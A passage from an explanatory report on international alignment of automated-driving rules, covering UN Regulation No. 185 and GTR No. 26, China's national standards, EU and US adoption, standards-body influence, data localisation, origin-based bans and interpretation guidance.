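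The same risk exists for texts drafted in parallel. A proposal of 10 June 2026 to amend the draft GTR, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation toolchain. China published its approval draft six days later, so a comparison with the January version of the GTR would have missed the proposed duty. In October 2026, after the UN had adopted the GTR, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that certain systems hand over control only if the user is available to drive, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If the UN adopts this change, any statement that the Chinese text covers the GTR will need to give the date of the GTR version compared.

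**Unstated extent of alignment.** In 2022 SESEC reported that the draft of the recommended standard GB/T 44721 was based on UN Regulation No. 157. At the time, that regulation covered only slow motorway driving, while the Chinese draft applied to every automated driving system on any road. The drafters had mainly used the UN provisions on activating the system and handing over control. "Based on" was accurate for those parts, but a reader could easily have taken it to describe the whole document.

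### A checklist for claims of alignment

In China, the drafting explanation is the first place to look for answers. Elsewhere a reader may have to ask the committee.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Which edition of the international text did the drafters use? | "The latest version", or no date |
| Is the standard identical, modified or not equivalent? | "Aligned", "harmonised" or "based on", with no list of changes |
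| Does a product that meets either text also meet the other? | The claim covers only one direction |
| Did the comparison include related standards and cross-references? | A subject seems to be missing, or a local standard replaces an international one |
| Did somebody compare the definitions in the original languages? | Two translations of the same term |
| Do equal limits come with equal tests? | The numbers match, but the start of timing, the dummy or the road surface does not |
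| What hazard or local condition explains each difference? | "National conditions", with no data |
| Did trading partners have time to comment? | The notification came after the text was final |

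## How an international text is agreed and becomes national law

A country that objects to part of an international text can depart from it in its own rules or try to change the text before other countries adopt it. Changing the text takes years of meetings, but if the country succeeds, its manufacturers can sell abroad without redesigning their products.

### Influence in ISO and IEC

IEC, which covers electrical technology, uses the same voting thresholds as ISO. In both, each country has one member and one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. But the experts settle most of the wording before the vote, so a country has more influence if it takes on a role earlier.

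| Role | What it lets a country do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Supply the first draft, which often fixes the structure and the terms | Four or five countries, depending on the committee's size, must offer experts |
| Expert in the working group | Suggest wording and object to it | Experts speak for themselves, not for their country |
| Convenor of the working group | Plan the meetings and judge when the experts agree | The committee appoints the convenor for up to three years |
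| Secretariat of the committee | Circulate drafts, prepare agendas and nominate the chair | It must stay neutral, and the country's standards body pays for the staff |

Britain benefited from having a draft ready. In 2020 its standards body published PAS 1883, a specification for describing an operational design domain (ODD), and a British researcher then led the work on ISO 34503, which covers the same subject. China led the work on ISO 34501, the vocabulary of test scenarios, but later adopted it only with changes, so leading a project evidently does not guarantee a text that the country can use as it stands.

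Employers usually pay for the experts' time and travel. Countries with large manufacturers therefore find it easier to fill these roles, and the experts they send often work for companies that will have to meet the standard.

### The Vienna Agreement

ISO and CEN, the European standards body, signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 to avoid writing two standards on the same subject. A joint project works like this:

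1. The two bodies decide which of them will lead. The agreement gives preference to ISO.
2. The leading body's experts write the draft.
3. The members of both bodies vote at the same time in separate ballots. CEN's count takes population into account, while ISO's does not.
4. If both ballots succeed, ISO and CEN publish the same text. CEN's members must then adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

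EN ISO 13482, on personal care robots, has both bodies' prefixes for this reason. IEC has a similar arrangement with CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, under the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016.

For a country outside Europe, a joint project is an efficient way to reach the European market, because one successful draft becomes the national standard in more than 30 countries. Those countries also have a lot of power if they vote together, since 11 votes against can stop a draft in an ISO ballot with 40 votes. When CEN leads, experts from outside Europe have little part in the drafting, so they have good reason to insist that ISO lead.

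EU law gives European experts another reason to care about the wording. If a standard is to support an EU law, its European edition needs an annex showing which legal requirements each clause covers. European experts will therefore want the planned standard on balancing robots, for example, to have clauses that match the Machinery Regulation. A Korean or American manufacturer may then find EU requirements in an ISO text that it uses at home.

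### Who led the UN drafting group

In the UN vehicle forum, by contrast, governments write and vote on the rules, though industry takes part in the drafting. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, the group that drafted the two driving texts had six co-chairs, from Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in the two years before the vote.

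Its four secretaries came from outside government departments. Two came from carmakers' associations, the American Automotive Policy Council and the international body OICA. The other two came from SAE International and JASIC, a Japanese centre for vehicle standards. Secretaries have no vote, but they usually keep the working draft and the record of decisions, so they know better than most delegates which questions are still unsettled.

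Several participants have claimed or received credit for leading the work. *Automated driving global code greenlit* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported that China had played a "leading and facilitating role", contributing dozens of technical proposals and data from its own road tests. It also named the other five co-chairs as joint leaders. The US representative thanked the American carmakers' council for its leadership.

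The records show that all of these countries were active, but not whose wording was adopted. A country can submit a dozen papers, and the group can reject most of them. To test a claim that a country led the work, a reader would have to compare its papers with the final text, clause by clause, and check whether anyone else had proposed the same thing.

Countries that don't hold a chair can gain influence by writing proposals together. For the October 2026 session, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted at least seven papers on how a vehicle hands control back to its user, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Of these, only Canada held a co-chair position. A joint paper spreads the work and shows other delegations that the idea already has support.

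Canada, France and Japan chair the new workshops on how authorities apply the texts, and the secretaries come from OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies. Those companies could earn fees from the assessments under discussion, so delegates should examine any advice calling for more outside testing as carefully as carmakers' requests for less. In June 2026 the forum also allowed SAE China, an engineering society, to take part, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

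### Why the UN adopted two texts

The 1958 Agreement suits countries that approve vehicles before sale. Canada and the United States rely on self-certification and never joined. China did not join either, although it has its own type approval. The 1998 Agreement lets all three negotiate common requirements without changing how they enforce them.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
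| Text on automated driving | Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
| Vote needed | Four-fifths of those voting | Nobody voting against |
| Result on 24 June 2026 | Unanimous | 12 in favour, 3 abstentions |
| Next step | Six months for objections | National procedures |
| Duty on a party | Accept other parties' approvals, if it applies the regulation | Start its national process, if it voted in favour |
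| Are approvals valid abroad? | Yes, among countries that apply the regulation | No |

*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, from CTV News, reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in the vote on the regulation. The article gives 13 votes for the GTR, but the official session report lists 12: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Nigeria, Norway, Russia, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

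The voting rules help explain why the two texts have the same technical content. Under the 1958 Agreement, 13 votes against would stop a regulation even if all 62 parties took part, and the EU casts the votes of its 27 member states. Under the 1998 Agreement, any single party can block a GTR. A common text therefore had to be acceptable to the EU, the United States and China. Richard Damm, who chairs GRVA, told the news agency AFP that the regulation was "not a compromise on safety". This is hard to check without knowing what the parties left out to reach agreement, but the need for consensus makes it easier to drop a disputed requirement than to keep it.

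Suppose the German authority approves a campus shuttle's automated driving system (ADS) under Regulation No. 185. Under mutual recognition, Japan must accept that approval if it applies the regulation, and cannot ask for the same assessment again. The approval mark contains an E and a number for the country that granted the approval. Cambodia, which joined the agreement in 2026, received E70, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

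Authorities can look up approvals in DETA, a shared UN database. According to GlobalAutoRegs entries, it held about 132,000 approvals from 22 authorities in June 2026 and 153,000 from 23 authorities by mid-November. The agreement has 62 parties, so a fairly small group of authorities supplies the approvals.

An approval under Regulation No. 185 covers the ADS, but the shuttle's brakes, lights and seats need their own approvals. CTV News overstated this when it reported that an automated vehicle from one country could be sold in the others "without further controls". Mutual recognition also does not permit anyone to run a driverless passenger service, because that permission depends on national and local traffic law.

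Under the 1998 Agreement, a party that votes for a global technical regulation (GTR) must put it through its own procedure for making such rules and report on progress, but does not have to adopt it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a party may incorporate all or part of a GTR, and that a party that cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing.

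The vote requires Canada, for example, to start its domestic process for considering the text and try to reach a decision, although Vorano (2026), in *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*, wrote that the country "will have to build its own domestic rules". Transport Canada had already consulted from March to May on whether winter highways, rural roads and mixed traffic posed risks that the global text might miss. The answers could support additional Canadian requirements or a decision not to adopt some of the text.

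### When Regulation No. 185 takes effect

The forum's vote did not bring the regulation into force. The 1958 Agreement gives governments time to object, and that period starts only when the UN Secretary-General formally notifies them.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2026 | The parties vote for the regulation |
| 28 July 2026 | The Secretary-General receives the text |
| 30 July 2026 | The Secretary-General notifies the parties, which starts the six-month period |
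| About 30 January 2027 | The regulation is adopted and enters into force, unless more than one-fifth of the parties have objected |

Stopping the regulation would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. In the United Nations notice, the text is a "draft" and its number is in square brackets. It was still legally a draft in early December 2026, so no authority could yet grant an approval under it.

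A party can also agree to the regulation but give notice that it will not apply it from the first day. The number of countries that accept approvals in early 2027 may therefore be well below 62.

Some reports gave a much earlier date. UN News expected the regulation to enter into force "in roughly one month", and ERTICO, a European partnership on intelligent transport, gave the date as late July 2026. Vorano gave both dates, saying the rules would take effect within about a month, with "broader enforcement" by January 2027. All three probably confused the start of the six-month period, which came about a month after the vote, with its end. On the day of the vote, GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, told AFP that he expected January 2027.

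Other regulations have taken about as long. The forum adopted new regulations in March 2026, and the UN expected them to enter into force on 20 October, seven months later. GTR No. 26 has no such waiting period. It entered the 1998 Agreement's global registry on the day of the vote, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law.

### The European Union

The EU votes in the forum on behalf of its members, and the Council, where national ministers meet, decides before each session how it will vote. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) went to the Council on 1 June, about three weeks before the vote, and recommended support for both driving texts. These decisions leave EU negotiators little freedom. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) for an earlier session, they could accept minor changes without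 going back to the Council. A country that wants EU support for a new clause should therefore raise it in the working party, months before the forum meets.

Once Regulation No. 185 enters into force, it will bind the EU under international law. The EU must then add it to its own type-approval law, which treats a UN regulation either as a requirement or as an alternative to an EU rule. In practice, the EU does this by changing a table in an annex. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) added a row for UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, 19 months after the EU published that regulation in November 2024. It also added a row for automated valet parking.

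That amendment predates the June vote and has no row for Regulation No. 185. The EU therefore still has to decide whether the UN text will replace its own 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles or become an alternative to them. Until it does, manufacturers depend on the 2022 rules, which the Commission originally limited to small series. The limit is 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. The Commission has lifted it only for automated valet parking, so the limit still applies to a driverless shuttle.

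By December 2026, then, the EU had voted for both texts, but it had not yet changed the approval route for most driverless vehicles.

### China

China moved fastest, issuing GB 44721-2026 on 30 July, 36 days after voting for the GTR, because it had drafted the national standard alongside the GTR. Inspectors will apply the Chinese standard, not the GTR itself, so later changes to the GTR will not affect manufacturers in China until the government amends the standard.

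A European certificate under Regulation No. 185 will not replace Chinese approval, although the manufacturer can reuse much of the evidence. ERTICO suggested that companies could validate one system for Europe, North America and Asia at the same time, "bypassing fragmented national regimes". This may be true of much of the engineering work, but not of the approvals.

Before the mandatory standard, the industry ministry approved Level 3 cars one model at a time. In December 2025 it approved a Changan car for speeds up to 50 km/h in a single lane of congested traffic on certain Chongqing expressways, and an Arcfox car for up to 80 km/h on certain Beijing highways, according to Ma. From July 2027 all new models will have to meet the same requirements.

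### The United States

NHTSA consulted on the draft GTR in January 2026, and the United States voted for it in June. To make the GTR binding, NHTSA would have to propose a federal standard, consider comments on it and issue a final rule. Federal standards must be objective, so the agency would have difficulty copying the GTR's provisions on safety cases unchanged.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published on 31 July, announced that work had begun on performance requirements for automated driving. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an SAE affiliate, supports a national performance standard. The research will continue until about 2029 if the partnership runs its full term. The standard could draw on the GTR, but NHTSA has not committed to adopting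 the UN text.

NHTSA is also accepting comments on new voluntary guidance until 31 July 2027. Congress is considering a federal framework, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* lists safety standards and state powers among the unresolved questions.

Companies do not have to wait for a standard. A car that meets the existing federal standards can have an automated driving system, and the maker of a shuttle without a steering wheel can apply for an exemption. One ground for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. NHTSA used to set fixed conditions for an exempted vehicle's whole life, but it now issues operating permissions that it can change as the software develops or problems appear. Granting an exemption is quicker than writing a standard, but the agency has to negotiate with each manufacturer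 separately, and two similar shuttles could get different conditions.

By December 2026 the United States had taken the first steps towards a national standard but had not made the GTR part of federal law.

### A country that applies UN Regulations without issuing approvals

Australia belongs to both agreements but has no authority that grants UN approvals. Its vehicle standards, the Australian Design Rules, often accept a UN approval as evidence that a vehicle complies. Australia could treat Regulation No. 185 the same way, by adopting a national rule that accepts a driving system approved in Germany or Japan.

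Accepting foreign approvals saves a smaller market the cost of assessing every safety case, but it means relying on foreign assessors. A German approval might rest on evidence from roads with right-hand traffic and no kangaroos. The approval would still be valid, but the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) might not include any Australian road. Australia therefore needs a way to check that the approved ODD covers the place where the company wants to operate, and powers to act if the vehicle drives badly there.

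Australia voted for the GTR in June 2026. The UN drafting group met in Sydney in October, and its agenda, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, included an item on "Australia's proposed framework".

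## Obstacles to alignment and how they are handled

Even when governments vote for the same text, a manufacturer may have different work to do in each country. In March 2026 the carmakers' association OICA praised the two UN driving texts for bridging the two vehicle treaties. It also asked for more harmonisation in how countries let people use the technology, according to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

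### Separate approvals and separate traffic laws

Several authorities may examine the same carmaker's safety management system. An auditor checks it for Regulation No. 185, and Chinese examiners check it again for GB 44721-2026. The US road safety agency may not ask about it until something goes wrong. The company therefore explains the same processes several times, in different formats. In October 2026 the European Commission suggested harmonising the audits and having authorities recognise each other's certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would help among parties to the 1958 Agreement, but China and the United States are not parties and would not have to accept the certificates.

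The car must also comply with the law of the country it is in. Under a proposal to amend Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer would summarise its traffic-rule assessment and its tests for every territory where the lane-keeping system can operate. Authorities in the receiving countries would get at least 30 days' notice before the approval, which would give them time to object to a system that does not account for their traffic rules. OICA and CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, are willing to share the documents but oppose compulsory notice, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The manufacturer still has to track every change in each country's law.

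A software setting can sometimes handle a difference between national laws. UN lighting experts are drafting rules for a marker lamp that shows other road users when the automated driving system (ADS) is driving. The lamp would come on automatically in countries that require it and stay off in countries that prohibit it, so the same car could be sold in both. Differences over the lamp's colour are harder to handle. The European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about turquoise, according to GlobalAutoRegs, while a Chinese draft proposes blue-green lamps. If the UN chooses another colour, manufacturers may need different lamps for China.

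Instructions from a police officer at a junction are harder to handle because gestures vary between countries. Under one proposed interpretation of the UN texts, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a system with a fallback user may respond by handing control to that person, but a driverless shuttle has no such user.

### Maps and driving data that must stay in the country

On 28 September 2026 China issued two mandatory standards on "spatiotemporal" data, which record where and when a vehicle sensed something. GB 48319-2026 covers the secure processing of the data, and GB 48320-2026 covers the sensing systems that collect them. Both take effect on 1 October 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. They began as projects of the Ministry of Natural Resources, which supervises mapping. Since 2022 the ministry has treated much of the road data collection by connected cars as surveying,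 which a foreign carmaker has to hire a licensed Chinese firm to do.

A foreign manufacturer therefore needs a Chinese partner and servers in China. If its car nearly hits a delivery rider in Wuhan, the engineers abroad who wrote the software may never see the recording. This conflicts with the UN texts, under which a manufacturer is expected to learn from its whole fleet.

The usual remedy is to analyse the recording in China and export only the finding, for example that a rider came out between two buses at 22 km/h. Governments are working on a common way to do this. In September GRVA set up a task force on exchanging information about traffic scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and the European Commission has proposed confidentiality rules for shared monitoring data. But the finding contains only what the analyst thought relevant, and nobody can run a new version of the perception network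 on it.

The restrictions may grow. A draft mandatory standard on vehicle data security is open for comment in China until 19 December 2026.

### Products excluded because of their origin

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned certain Chinese and Russian technology from connected passenger vehicles. The ban covers automated driving software and the systems that connect a car to outside networks. It applies to software from model year 2027 and to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the United States from model year 2027, even if they build them there.

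A Chinese car could comply fully with GTR No. 26, which both China and the United States voted for, and still be barred from the American market. A European carmaker that buys its driving software from a Chinese developer needs a second supplier for its American models.

Drone makers face a similar barrier. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models on the list cannot get the radio authorisation they need to be sold, but models authorised earlier can stay on the market. In January 2026 the commission exempted some drones until 1 January 2027, including those on a Defense Department list of approved models.

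Companies can apply for an authorisation or split their supply chains. Better safety evidence does not help, because the exclusion depends on who controls the supplier or where the factory is. A cybersecurity audit helps only a little, because the American concern is partly that a foreign government could order a supplier to change the software later, and an audit of the current version cannot rule that out.

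### Texts that change at different speeds

Regulation No. 185 takes about a year to go from GRVA's adoption of the draft in January 2026 to entry into force in January 2027. At the same pace, amendments drafted by January 2028 would take effect around January 2029. The matching changes to the GTR would enter the UN registry on the day of the vote, about six months before the amendments took effect, so the two texts would differ during that time.

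China's standard could lag much further behind. If the industry ministry opened a revision project on the day of a UN vote in June 2028, the normal deadlines would give it until August 2030 to issue the new text. Manufacturers would then need time to comply. In the meantime, a company would have to maintain two versions of its software or, if the two texts don't contradict each other, build every car to the stricter one.

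Drafting the two texts in parallel, as China did in 2026, avoids most of this delay, but the national committee may copy a clause that the UN later drops.

### Standards that people cannot read or freely use

UN regulations are free to download, but most standards bodies sell their documents. One example is BSI's *Road vehicles*, which gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems. A large carmaker can easily afford such documents, but a small shuttle company may need dozens of them, and a cyclists' group that wants to comment on a safety case may not be able to afford any.

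Free UN texts can also refer readers to paid ones. In July 2026, a proposal for the UN guidance listed five documents on safety indicators, all from SAE or an affiliated consortium. Another proposed interpretation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have vehicles release their recorded data through an interface that meets a "publicly available standard". Read literally, that phrase includes standards sold to the public, so a crash investigator might have to buy the specification before reading the data.

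In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to several European toy-safety standards, because they form part of EU law. The same reasoning could apply to European standards for vehicles and robots that support a law. The ruling does not make ISO's catalogue free, and standards bodies rely on sales to fund their work.

Language is another barrier. China publishes its mandatory standards online in Chinese, but most English versions are unofficial. In November 2026, the industry ministry's notice on two draft standards also mentioned foreign-language versions of two others. Official translations reduce the risk of misreading a term, but they can appear after foreign companies have had to start designing.

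A standard can require patented technology. In August 2020 a court in Mannheim found that Daimler's connected cars infringed a Nokia patent on 4G mobile communication and granted an injunction that could have stopped sales in Germany. Daimler took a licence in 2021.

ISO, IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) ask holders of patents needed to implement a standard to declare whether they will license them free or on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If a holder refuses, the standard must not depend on that patent. But the policy does not define a reasonable price, and a company that never joined the committee may reveal its patent after the standard is published.

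Goal-based rules reduce the problem of patents because engineers can design around them. Engineers cannot do this under rules on communication between vehicles, since every car has to use the same signals. In November 2026, China sought final comments on a recommended standard for safety warnings sent through direct communication.

### Who can attend the meetings

The UN drafting group held or planned sessions in Shanghai, Bangkok, Brussels, Sydney and The Hague in 2026. A ministry with only two vehicle engineers can hardly spare one for about five weeks a year to attend them all. About 90 people took part in one of the 2026 sessions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group works in English and decides by consensus, in practice among those who attend.

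A manufacturer of minibuses for unpaved roads may find that the guidance has no example similar to its vehicles, and then has to persuade each assessor separately.

Delegates who attend online avoid the fare but still give up working time. A delegate in Lagos would have to join a 9 a.m. session in Sydney at 11 p.m. the night before. Joint papers let countries that already have experts share the work. Countries without experts would need training or funded places, and the implementation workshops are the closest thing available so far.

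### One text, several readings

Two competent authorities can read the same sentence differently, and mutual recognition then spreads the more lenient reading. A manufacturer may also prepare evidence for one reading and find that its assessor uses the other.

In October 2026 Britain listed more than 20 flaws in the driving texts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They include an illogical definition of "critical occurrence", the undefined term "area of operation", missing units and a standard miscited as "ISO 9001 Automotive". In one annex of the GTR, several cross-references use the numbering of Regulation No. 185, so that one points to paragraph 7.3.1.13 instead of 5.3.1.13. GRVA is due to consider a correction in January 2027.

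The UN experts wrote a Guidance and Interpretation Document to explain wording that is unclear but not wrong. It sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples, and covers topics from definitions to reporting after sale. In May, some delegations wanted the guidance early, while others feared that a change of schedule would disrupt their national consultations, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). At a meeting in Brussels in July, the experts worked through nearly 60 requests for changes.

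#### What "real-time" driving means

The UN texts define the driving task as the "real-time" functions needed to operate the vehicle. OICA and CLEPA's *Clarification of "real-time" as used in definitions of tactical and operational functions* (2026) asked in April whether a system had to perceive and plan from sensor data alone or could also use other information, such as a map. The associations wanted an answer that technical inspectors could use in tests.

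Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h approaches a bend that it should take at 50 km/h. If its map shows the bend from 145 m away, the car can slow down at a gentle 2 m/s². If it relies on cameras that detect the bend only from 100 m away, it has to brake at 2.9 m/s². An inspector who thought real-time driving excluded maps might insist on testing the car with its map switched off, while another might pass the same car without that test.

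Interpretation B4, which the experts added to the draft guidance before the November 2026 session, allows the use of the map. This is a sensible reading, because human drivers also use what they know about a road. However, it leaves the assessor to ask what happens when the map is wrong, for instance after roadworks have moved the bend.

#### Interpretations that leave a difference in place

Other entries in the guidance clarify terms. The driving texts use both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and an earlier draft of the guidance stated that the experts had not agreed on definitions. A replacement listed by GlobalAutoRegs explains that the two terms were never meant to differ. Both cover cases in which the system needs help with a decision but continues to do all the driving.

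Under a proposed entry for buses and lorries, a crash can count as a critical occurrence if the vehicle's speed changes by more than a set amount, which may differ between manufacturers. The UN regulation on crash recorders for heavy vehicles has no representative limit, so the manufacturer could choose its own trigger, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The change in speed chosen as the trigger for reporting a crash could greatly affect which crashes are counted. If a 12-tonne bus hits a parked 1.2-tonne car at 50 km/h and the two move on together, the bus slows by 4.5 km/h while the car is thrown forward at 45 km/h. With a trigger of 8 km/h, the value that UN rules use for recorders in cars, the bus would not register a crash that could kill the people in the car. Other reporting criteria might catch it, but two manufacturers using different triggers could still report different numbers of crashes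 for identical driving. In October the European Commission proposed setting limits for every vehicle category.

The guidance is not binding, so an authority can reject one of its examples without breaking a rule. Its proposed introduction, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, describes the examples as neither definitive nor compulsory and requires assessors to judge each safety case on its own merits. This flexibility suits a goal-based regulation, because a fixed list of acceptable answers would gradually become a prescriptive standard. The UN plans to issue the guidance in English, French and Russian, so Chinese and Japanese assessors will depend on their own translations.

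#### The workshops and the second phase

Written guidance cannot address every question, so GRVA also created workshops on implementation. At the first, on 15 October 2026, participants confirmed the officers and asked members to send in questions. The workshops cover both treaties and are open to all participants in the UN vehicle forum. China and Britain provide "ambassadors", who carry questions to the group that drafts amendments. The workshops can recommend an interpretation or propose an amendment (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but their terms give them no power to overrule an authority.

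Amending the texts is the only way to make an interpretation binding.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | GRVA approves the guidance and the terms of the second-phase drafting group |
| 16–20 November 2026 | The forum has the revised guidance and a request for the second-phase mandate before it |
| 7–11 December 2026 | First session of the second-phase group, in The Hague |
| January 2027 | GRVA reviews the guidance again |
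| March 2027 | Possible adoption of the guidance by the forum |
| January 2028 | Intermediate draft amendments due |
| November 2028 | The workshops' mandate ends |
| January 2029 | Final draft amendments due |

The forum had the guidance only as an informal paper, so the November session was never meant to give it final adoption. The public record so far contains the seven parties' request for the mandate but not the forum's answer.

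Remote support is one of many subjects on the second-phase work list. Britain has proposed starting by separating four activities that people often confuse: disabling a system remotely, monitoring a fleet, giving a vehicle information, and driving it.

Japan has collected views on end-to-end systems. Governments and companies broadly agreed that Regulation No. 185 can apply to these systems and should not treat them as a special case, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They also thought it important to be able to explain a system's decisions and find the root cause of a failure. Japan now wants to discuss whether this requires an amendment or only new guidance.

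The workshops are due to end two months before the last drafts arrive. Unless GRVA extends the workshops, authorities will have no shared forum to discuss the amended texts when they start to apply them.

### What alignment is worth

UN officials describe the benefits without giving a figure. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), GRVA's secretary, François Guichard, listed certainty for manufacturers, greater consumer confidence and the ability to expand across markets. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that fragmented national approaches had worried manufacturers.

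The second-phase group would also develop the statement of technical rationale and justification that accompanies a GTR, and a cost-benefit analysis would fit naturally there. The cost of GTR No. 26 is difficult to estimate in advance because much of it lies in the evidence for the safety case, and the text does not specify how much evidence is enough. The first approvals under Regulation No. 185 should provide better data, if authorities ask companies to record what they spent.

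In 2015 the economists Caroline Freund and Sarah Oliver, of the Peterson Institute in Washington, estimated that harmonising American and European car rules would raise transatlantic car trade by at least 20%. The estimate covers conventional vehicles and may not apply to automated ones, whose sales also depend on traffic law and the security exclusions.

The cost per vehicle of meeting a separate national standard depends on how many vehicles a company sells. Suppose one extra national version costs €5 million to develop, test and approve. A carmaker that sells 100,000 cars pays €50 per car, while a company that sells 500 shuttles pays €10,000 per shuttle. Small manufacturers therefore gain most from alignment, and so do buyers in small countries, which manufacturers might otherwise skip.

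The safety benefit is less certain. Another study from 2015, led by the University of Michigan and Sweden's Chalmers University, compared how cars built to American and European rules performed in crashes. The European cars protected people better in frontal and side crashes, and the American ones did better in rollovers. Two sets of rules can look about equally safe overall but protect people from different dangers, so replacing one with the other would help some road users and harm others.

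Common definitions could bring a clearer benefit by letting authorities combine their data. One fleet of 1,000 vehicles would need about four years without a death to show that it met the EU's indicative target, but ten such fleets in ten countries could accumulate the same number of operating hours in about five months. The data can be combined this way only if the fleets run the same software in comparable conditions and the authorities count events the same way.

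### The case for national differences

Local hazards are the most familiar argument for diverging from international standards. The UN guidance partly accommodates them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, under a proposed entry, manufacturers would take national circumstances into account when they explain what a competent and careful driver would do. A foreign assessor may still miss some of these circumstances, so a receiving country has reason to publish its own test scenarios and ask manufacturers to use them.

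Separate rules also let countries experiment. For example, nobody yet knows how many driverless vehicles one person can safely supervise. Jiangmen, a city in southern China, allows three per remote safety officer, while Shanghai starts at one and requires approval for more. If both cities published comparable incident data, other authorities could learn from the difference. A single worldwide ratio would prevent this comparison. Supporters of alignment can reply that experiments need common definitions, such as what counts as an incident, and that cities can vary their operating permits without changing the technical requirements for the vehicle.

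Sovereignty raises the separate question of who should decide how much risk the public accepts. China's industry ministry justified its additions to the GTR by citing the state of domestic industry and the needs of its regulators. A separate Chinese plan for 2026–2030 aims for automated vehicles that are substantially safer than human drivers. This target may or may not be stricter than the UN benchmark, because the plan refers to human drivers in general, while the UN texts refer to competent and careful ones. Either way, a government that answers for deaths on its roads has a fair claim to set the level of acceptable risk. The 1958 Agreement allows for this by letting a party decline to apply a regulation. The claim is weaker when a government cites "domestic industry" to protect local companies from competition.

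The most serious objection is that alignment can spread a mistake. The reaction-time model in Regulation No. 157 allowed some crashes that real drivers had avoided, and India had already copied most of that regulation into a draft. If every country uses the same benchmark, no country has results from a better one to compare it with. Mistakes are also slow to correct, because the drafting group needs consensus and a change agreed in early 2028 would take effect about a year later.

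Defenders of the 2026 texts can argue that the texts set few numerical limits, so there are fewer to get wrong. The texts also require manufacturers to report problems in service, which should expose a weak requirement sooner than crash statistics used to. Both points have some force, but reporting will reveal a weakness only if the definitions work, and Britain found faults in the definitions within four months of the vote. Drafters would do better to align definitions, data formats and reporting rules first, and let numerical limits differ between countries until there is enough evidence to choose a common limit.
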